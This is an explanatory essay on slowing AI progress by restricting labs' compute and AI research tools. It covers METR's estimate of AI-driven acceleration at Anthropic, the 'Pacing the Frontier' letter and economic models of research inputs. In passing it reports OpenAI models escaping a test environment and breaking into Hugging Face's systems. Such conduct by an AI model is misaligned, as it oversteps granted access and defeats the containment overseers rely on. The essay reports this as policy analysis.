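# Restricting AI labs' access to research tools and automated research as a way to slow AI progress

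## What AI labs use to do research, and the proposals to limit it

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their research depends on researchers, computing power, data and software, which now includes AI models that write code and run experiments. Some researchers, executives and policy analysts want to be able to slow AI progress by limiting these resources. A government might cap the computing power that labs use for research. A lab might keep its newest models out of its own research, or refuse to let other developers use them for theirs. These ideas drew wide attention in 2026, as AI systems took over a large part of the work of building new ones.

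### The inputs

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the staff who do most of the technical work into research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. In practice the jobs overlap a good deal.

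Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. The biggest single job is the training run, a long computation that adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model does well on its training data. Researchers also run many smaller experiments around each big run, training small models to find out whether an idea is worth more compute. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, use compute at every step. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Training, experiments and the lab's own agents together make up its research compute. The rest goes to external inference, which means running finished models for paying customers or the public.

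The data was once mostly text and code from the internet, but it now also includes practice tasks with automatic scoring, called reinforcement learning environments. The software ranges from training code to the systems that keep thousands of chips working on one job.

### From an idea to a new model

Researchers need code to test an idea, such as a change to the training procedure that might let a model learn the same amount from less compute. Until early 2025, people nearly always wrote that code. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

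Researchers then run a cheap test, training one small model with the change and one without, and comparing the two. AI agents can launch and monitor these runs, restart any that fail and tune the code. On some narrow versions of this work, Anthropic's models are already much faster than skilled people. Language models also evaluate much of the output. Toner and colleagues describe labs using them as judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions to problems.

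If the change helps, the team tries it on larger models, since a gain on a small model may disappear on a larger one. The change eventually goes into a full training run, where many mundane things can go wrong. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and some brief context. Claude tried one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, instead of the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect. Labs later train the model in reinforcement learning environments, which AI tools can help build. One lab employee at a CSET workshop said he was using them to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have built alone.

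A lab's own staff often get a new model first. Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its own work. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, say it begins weeks to months before public release. During that time, researchers are already using the new model to work on their next ideas.

AI research automation means using AI systems to do work that improves AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

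The models mostly lack judgement about what to try, though they may be acquiring some. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

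Anthropic also collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, to the human's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic reports in a footnote that on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the 64% seems to be largely a result of comparing the model with poor human choices, and good researchers at their best still seem to make better decisions than the models. Anthropic puts more weight on the improvement from 51%, which its best model of November 2025 scored on the same wrong turns.

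Capabilities also spread beyond the lab that developed them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a developer with access to a rival's product can copy some of its capabilities. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the necessary hardware can run it. Both make it harder to restrict who can use AI for research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. But in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

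### Why people want a brake on this process in particular

In July 2025 CSET held a closed meeting on automated AI research with people from frontier labs, government, academia and civil society. Participants affirmed the worries that people understand and oversee less of the research as AI systems do more of it, and that if research speeds up, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Toner and colleagues add that a huge acceleration could happen in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems started operating outside it.

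Participants disagreed widely about how likely that is, and the report describes four ways things could go. In the explosive scenario, automation speeds up research only slightly at first, perhaps by 20%, but better models automate more of the work, and the multiplier rises to 10, then 100, then 1,000. In a "fizzle", automation keeps spreading, but each round of research yields too little to sustain the acceleration. The third scenario follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less because the slow parts take up a growing share of the total time. If AI writes all the code but people still have to invent the research programmes, the pace of progress depends on how fast people can do that. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do.

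The workshop found that data may not show in advance whether progress will be fast or slow. Someone who expects slow progress can point to a task that models handle badly, such as operating a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress can answer that better tooling will soon fix it. If the second person then cites the growing share of automated tasks, the first can reply that those were the easy ones. This makes it hard to justify limits on automated research now, but also risky to wait for proof before developing them. Participants broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and deserve preparation. Toner and colleagues put much of their emphasis on transparency, since outsiders depend on whatever the labs choose to publish.

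OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In a piece Anthropic published on June 4, 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say they think the most likely future is one where AI does most of the development work and people still set directions and judge results. They say Amdahl's law already applies, because Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. If full recursive self-improvement arrived instead, they expect the pace to depend on compute and on how quickly AI systems find more efficient algorithms. Compute would then be an obvious thing to limit.

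They want the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, but they think a real pause would have to meet fairly strict conditions. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also need to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheated might take the lead. A single lab could pause immediately, but they think this would mostly change which lab is ahead.

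Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* points out that Anthropic published the piece days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he doubted the call was genuine, gave a coordinated slowdown "zero chance", and saw the figures on AI-written code as a sign of a helpful tool rather than a great leap. Doubts about motive don't show that the figures are wrong, but they matter more than usual here because most of the evidence is Anthropic's own internal data, and in several cases Claude did the grading.

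### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading labs believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which means moderating how fast labs develop more capable models.

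The letter's signers ask for the tools, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. Some coverage missed this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as telling Fortune that "they don't want a pause". The letter also does not name a threshold, a mechanism or an input to restrict.

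A copy of the site made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count later passed 1,300. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed. OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), notes that Elon Musk's xAI was absent and relays a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These are first-day figures, so they are weak evidence of what the other employees thought.

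In their own comments, the signatories disagree more than the wording suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants coordination to slow what he calls a deadly race. His colleague Micah Carroll writes that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvise in a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead, and Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hopes that the tools will not be "expansive or excessive".

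People at AI labs disagree about what slowing down would mean. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes it to mean moving effort into safety research without reducing the overall pace of research. Lauren Deason of Meta asks for the term to be made clearer. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI makes the comment most relevant to restricting research tools. He warns that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced capabilities will move into private systems, and the result may be to "slow access without slowing the frontier".

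From the other side, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the statement progress but accused its drafters of being too mild. He wanted them to ask for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on substance but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. Given the comments, Mowshowitz is probably right, so the long list of names is evidence that signers support preparing a way to slow or stop research, but not that they support using it.

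### The possible restrictions

Some limits on access were already in force or under way that summer. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Other ideas remain proposals. A compute floor would require a lab to devote a minimum share of its compute to a specified use, limiting what is left for making models more capable. A model-age rule would bar labs from using a model in AI research until a set number of months after it finished training. Fist and Khan propose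 shifting resources from the riskiest automated research to safety work and wider use of AI.

| Input | Whose access shrinks | Who imposes the limit | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Foreign labs | A government | US export controls on AI chips |
| Research compute | Labs in one country | A government | A cap, or a compute floor |
| Research compute | Frontier labs in several countries | A treaty | The verified slowdown that Anthropic describes |
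| Models | The lab itself | The lab | OpenAI's lockdown of its unreleased model |
| Models | The lab itself | A government or a treaty | A model-age rule |
| Models | Rival developers | The lab that supplies the model | The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Models | Foreign users | A government | The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic |
| Model outputs, for distillation | Rival and foreign labs | The supplier, with or without government help | The crackdown that Amodei wants |
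| Software, such as coding agents | Rival labs | The supplier | Closing a competitor's account |

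## How much AI tools speed up AI research now

A ban on AI tools can slow a lab down only by as much as the tools were speeding it up, so the size of that speedup limits what many of these restrictions could achieve.

The speedup, s, is the rate of research progress with AI tools divided by the rate without them, if staff, chips and other inputs stay the same. If a lab gives up its tools for T months and then gets them back, it does work in those months that would have taken T/s months with the tools. Every later milestone therefore arrives T − T/s months late, or T(1 − 1/s).

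A six-month withdrawal delays the lab by about 1.4 months if s is 1.3, three months if s is 2 and four months if s is 3. Even at s = 10, the delay is only 5.4 months, because people without AI tools still make some progress. The formula leaves out anything the lab might do in response, such as hiring more people or saving up experiments until the tools come back. It also assumes that researchers work as well without the tools as they did before they had them, which may not be true of people who have let Claude write most of their code for a year.

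### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speedup at a frontier lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free usage.

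METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on each stage of training and the compute it used, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. But Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

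The part of METR's case that outsiders can inspect rests mostly on one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic keeps its own version, called the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

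This result depends a good deal on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the view that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He grants that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

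METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is a judgement, not a statistical result. Team members still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, though most came to believe the figure of about two.

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it kept growing but not at an increasing rate. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

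80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from a career advice organisation, reviews the reasoning that remains public. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The podcast also cites timing as evidence, because the scores began rising faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR thinks other causes mattered a lot at exactly that point, which weakens this evidence.

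The rest of the reasoning is secret because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and so make the risks worse. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

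That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic had also been tracking for months how much AI speeds up AI research, because some of its commitments depend on the answer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy lists the safeguards it plans to adopt as its models become more capable, and one of the policy's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) summarises the version of this test that took effect in July 2026. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

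The test has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automating research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or some other input. A high score for one new model would not meet these conditions by itself.

This helps to explain why Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that come out with its models, found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI in June or September 2026. In the spring, much of the apparent acceleration came from Mythos Preview alone. In May, Benjamin Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single data point should hardly change an estimate of the trend. He also suggested that the jump might reflect Anthropic catching up after being behind on the index, or an unusually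 large amount of training compute, which would bring later progress forward without making the next round any faster. Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggested a model about five times as large.

By September, estimates were available for more models, but they still put the speedup below 2x. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9x, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays its explanation that this figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

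Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to 80,000 Hours. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, because the confidence interval on a similar estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

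Anthropic has since changed its answer. Cotra quotes the company's stock market filing as saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's latest filing says it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Investors may like to hear that research is going faster, but crossing the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security work, so it is hard to say which way these incentives would bias its figures.

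Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than either estimate. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

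Cotra thinks a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. She starts from the fact that models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If each used to add one unit of progress a year, and larger training runs still add one, better methods must add three to double the total from two to four. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace with no extra compute requires nine times the labour.

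Cotra's own range is about four to nine, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the Slack poll results, but the agreement doesn't confirm either number, because her estimate depends heavily on how easily labour can replace compute, and the polls would be weak evidence even if they matched it exactly.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse, and objected to how Anthropic had framed it. Besides the published report, METR had a private supplement from Anthropic containing an internal review of the report and some results from the company's monitoring for signs of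 acceleration.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the research itself. This objection now looks like the more important one. In October, Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

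In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, by its automation index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the index.

The index can't be converted directly into a speedup. But if the 26% had previously taken people 26% of their time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else went at the old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. So if AI has come close to doubling the pace, most of the gain must come from help with work that people still lead. A rule that only stopped AI systems from running projects by themselves would leave that help in place.

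### Reasons for caution

METR's own earlier research is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

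The slowdown result is out of date because the developers used tools from early 2025, when coding agents were much less capable than they are now. METR (2026) gave newer data from a follow-up experiment in its February progress report. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

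Maintaining open-source software differs from AI research, and neither experiment gives a value of s for Anthropic. Still, the gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is a problem for any estimate that relies on interviews or polls.

People have also questioned what the benchmark scores show. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the scores, although 80,000 Hours says almost every version came out at around two. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in capability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates an acceleration of only about 1.4.

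LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. The user thinks the data rule out a jump with no change in pace afterwards, but fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

METR itself gets about 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which would make its earlier progress an unusually slow baseline. Another is that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models were.

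Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic left unredacted. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and says he ended up convinced. Someone who trusts only the public evidence could still reasonably settle on 1.4 or 1.6, since having much confidence in the twofold figure requires some trust in the hidden evidence METR saw.

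Fewer people now defend the lowest estimates. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's report surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who said after reading it that he had been seriously wrong, so his earlier figure is no longer a current estimate to compare with METR's.

Ramez Naam makes a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He looks at time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete at a given success rate. OpenAI's horizon at 80% success on real internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmarks would predict. Naam had already interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in September, in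 *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*.

Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. METR acknowledges the same weakness in the AECI and limits its own claim to well-defined tasks. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

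Naam's figures do not give a value of s, though, because a model that fails at most week-long projects can still save a researcher hours every day on short tasks. He also uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI. His evidence is stronger against forecasts that AI will soon run whole research projects than against the claim that it has nearly doubled one lab's pace by assisting people.

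METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates may have risen again recently, and further automation could add to the acceleration. The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much even as AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

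### From METR's estimate to a delay

METR's figure of two compares heavy use of AI with lighter use, while s compares using AI tools with using none. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI tools. The way they used those tools changed in 2025, as Claude went from suggesting code for engineers to paste to running code itself. We therefore can't put two into the formula as s and conclude that six months without AI tools would set Anthropic back three months.

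For example, if AI tools already made progress 1.2 times as fast in the baseline period, and AI caused all of the later doubling, s would be 2.4. A complete six-month ban would then delay progress by 3.5 months. The 1.2 is only an illustration, because the true figure can't be worked out from METR's ratio.

Other inputs push the estimate in the opposite direction. AI is not the only thing that changed at Anthropic after October 2025, and METR attributes about a fifth of the current acceleration to other causes. If progress went from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have reached 1.2 without the additional help from AI. The newer tools then multiply the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives the following delays for a lab that has to go back for six months to tools like those of the baseline period:

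| Acceleration | Speedup from the newer tools | Delay from six months on older tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 | 1.1 months |
| 1.4 (Ord's estimate) | 1.3 | 1.4 months |
| 2 (METR's best guess) | 1.7 | 2.4 months |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.1 | 3.2 months |

The 80% is a guess, and Ord does not endorse it, so applying it to his figure probably overstates AI's contribution. In late 2026, six months on the older tools would plausibly delay Anthropic by one to three months. Losing AI tools altogether would delay it longer, but there is no good measurement of how much longer.

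These are delays in reaching a given level of capability. Research into better methods would fall further behind, because larger training runs would keep improving the models even if that research slowed. Cotra estimates that research into better methods must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. At those speeds, losing the tools for six months would set that research back by 3.6 to 4 months.

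The same ban would delay a lab more if it came later and the tools kept improving. If s reached 5, a six-month ban would set the lab back 4.8 months. METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The assessment covers only Anthropic, and a lab that relies less on AI in its research would lose less time under the same ban.

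## How cuts in compute and in AI labour slow research

The measured speedups give a rough idea of what a lab would lose without its AI tools, but not of what it would lose if it kept the tools and gave up half its chips. Nobody has published a test of this at a frontier lab, so most analysis comes from economists, who already had a formula for how two inputs combine into one output.

### Labour and compute in one formula

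Applied to AI research, the formula is:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, or how fast a lab finds better methods. L is labour, both human researchers and AI agents that do the same work. K is the compute available for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

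If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, the two are complements. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers eventually produces ideas faster than the chips can test them, so output can't rise past a certain limit. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. A lab can then make up for a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments more carefully, or for a shortage of researchers by trying more things at random.

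Suppose that a = 0.5 and K = 1, and that AI agents have raised L from 1 to 10. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or 1.82, compared with 1 before the agents arrived. Removing the agents takes output back to 1, a loss of 45%. Halving compute instead gives 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/0.5), or 0.95, a loss of 48%. The same steps with other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Output with agents | Loss from removing the agents | Loss from halving experiment compute |
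|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 45% | 48% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 68% | 29% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 77% | 14% |

At σ = 0.5, a shortage of chips was already holding research back, so the agents never added much, and losing half the chips more than cancels their contribution. At σ = 2, the agents do most of the research and can largely make up for missing chips. The better way to slow a lab therefore depends on σ. Over six months, removing the agents would set research back by 2.7 months at σ = 0.5 and 4.6 months at σ = 2, while halving experiment compute would set it back by 2.9 months at σ = 0.5 but only 0.8 months at σ = 2.

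The table assumes that labour and compute were about equally scarce before the agents were introduced. If they are instead equally scarce now, with the agents in use, removing the agents reduces output more than halving compute does, by 82% compared with 33% at σ = 0.5 and by 57% compared with 27% at σ = 2.

A commenter raised this starting-point problem on Davidson's (2025) post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which uses the same formula with a = 0.5. Davidson replied that labs were paying very high salaries to top researchers who kept asking for more compute, so neither input could be the only bottleneck. The reply dates from early 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at a lab like Anthropic, so it supports the assumption behind the table.

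For estimating the loss from a ban on agents, a good measurement of the speedup they provide, s, would be more useful than the formula, because the loss is 1 − 1/s. But σ still matters for predicting the effect of a compute cut and how much more a lab will gain as it adds agents.

### What labs' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI labs. The paper uses figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers are substitutes, labs should have bought so much more compute per employee that its share of the budget rose, whereas if they are complements, that share should have fallen.

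Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments a lab could run on models nearly as large as its biggest. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so experiments may have to grow as the models do. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

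The answer depends on which price is used, because the two moved in opposite directions. Compute got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute over the same period. If the price was falling, that growing share suggests that labs were replacing labour with compute, but if it was rising, it suggests that they couldn't do without compute.

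The data are thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, σ is unaffected, but a ratio that changed over time would affect it. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

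Even the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute for OpenAI in 2024 is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of the company's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

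Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in all their robustness checks. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, σ is 2.30 in the first version and about zero in the second. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the first estimate drops to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. It fell from 2.58 to −0.10, which is a reason to distrust the higher figure but only weak evidence for the lower one.

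Both of them also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls these findings inconclusive. The data end in 2024 and treat all labour as human, so they can't show whether AI agents substitute for compute more or less easily than people do. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get and compare the results. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

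The effect of a small cut can be estimated from a lab's budget alone. If the lab spends its money sensibly, cutting an input by 1% should reduce research output by roughly 1% multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending at a frontier lab, with the rest going on researchers. If compute's share is two thirds, a 10% cut in experiment compute would reduce research output by about 7%, and a 10% cut in labour would reduce it by about 3%. This method is of little use for estimating the effect of removing nine tenths of the labour at once. It also assumes that labs buy research compute only for the research it yields now, and not partly to secure chips for later use.

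### What researchers expect, and smaller experiments

People who run the experiments may know things about σ that can't be inferred from budgets. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed. The company would then have 900 times as much cognitive labour. Its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would get extra compute to run the copies.

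The researchers thought AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast. Individual guesses ranged from three years of progress in two years to 60 years of progress in three years. Most said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments, and one said there was already a backlog.

In the formula with a = 0.5 and K = 1, multiplying labour by 900 doubles output if σ is about 0.5 and raises it 20-fold if σ is about 0.93. At σ = 1, output would rise 30-fold. Even the optimistic 20-fold end of the range implies that labour and compute are complements, though only just. Some of the shortfall from 30-fold could come from AI copies getting in each other's way, which would make σ look lower than it is.

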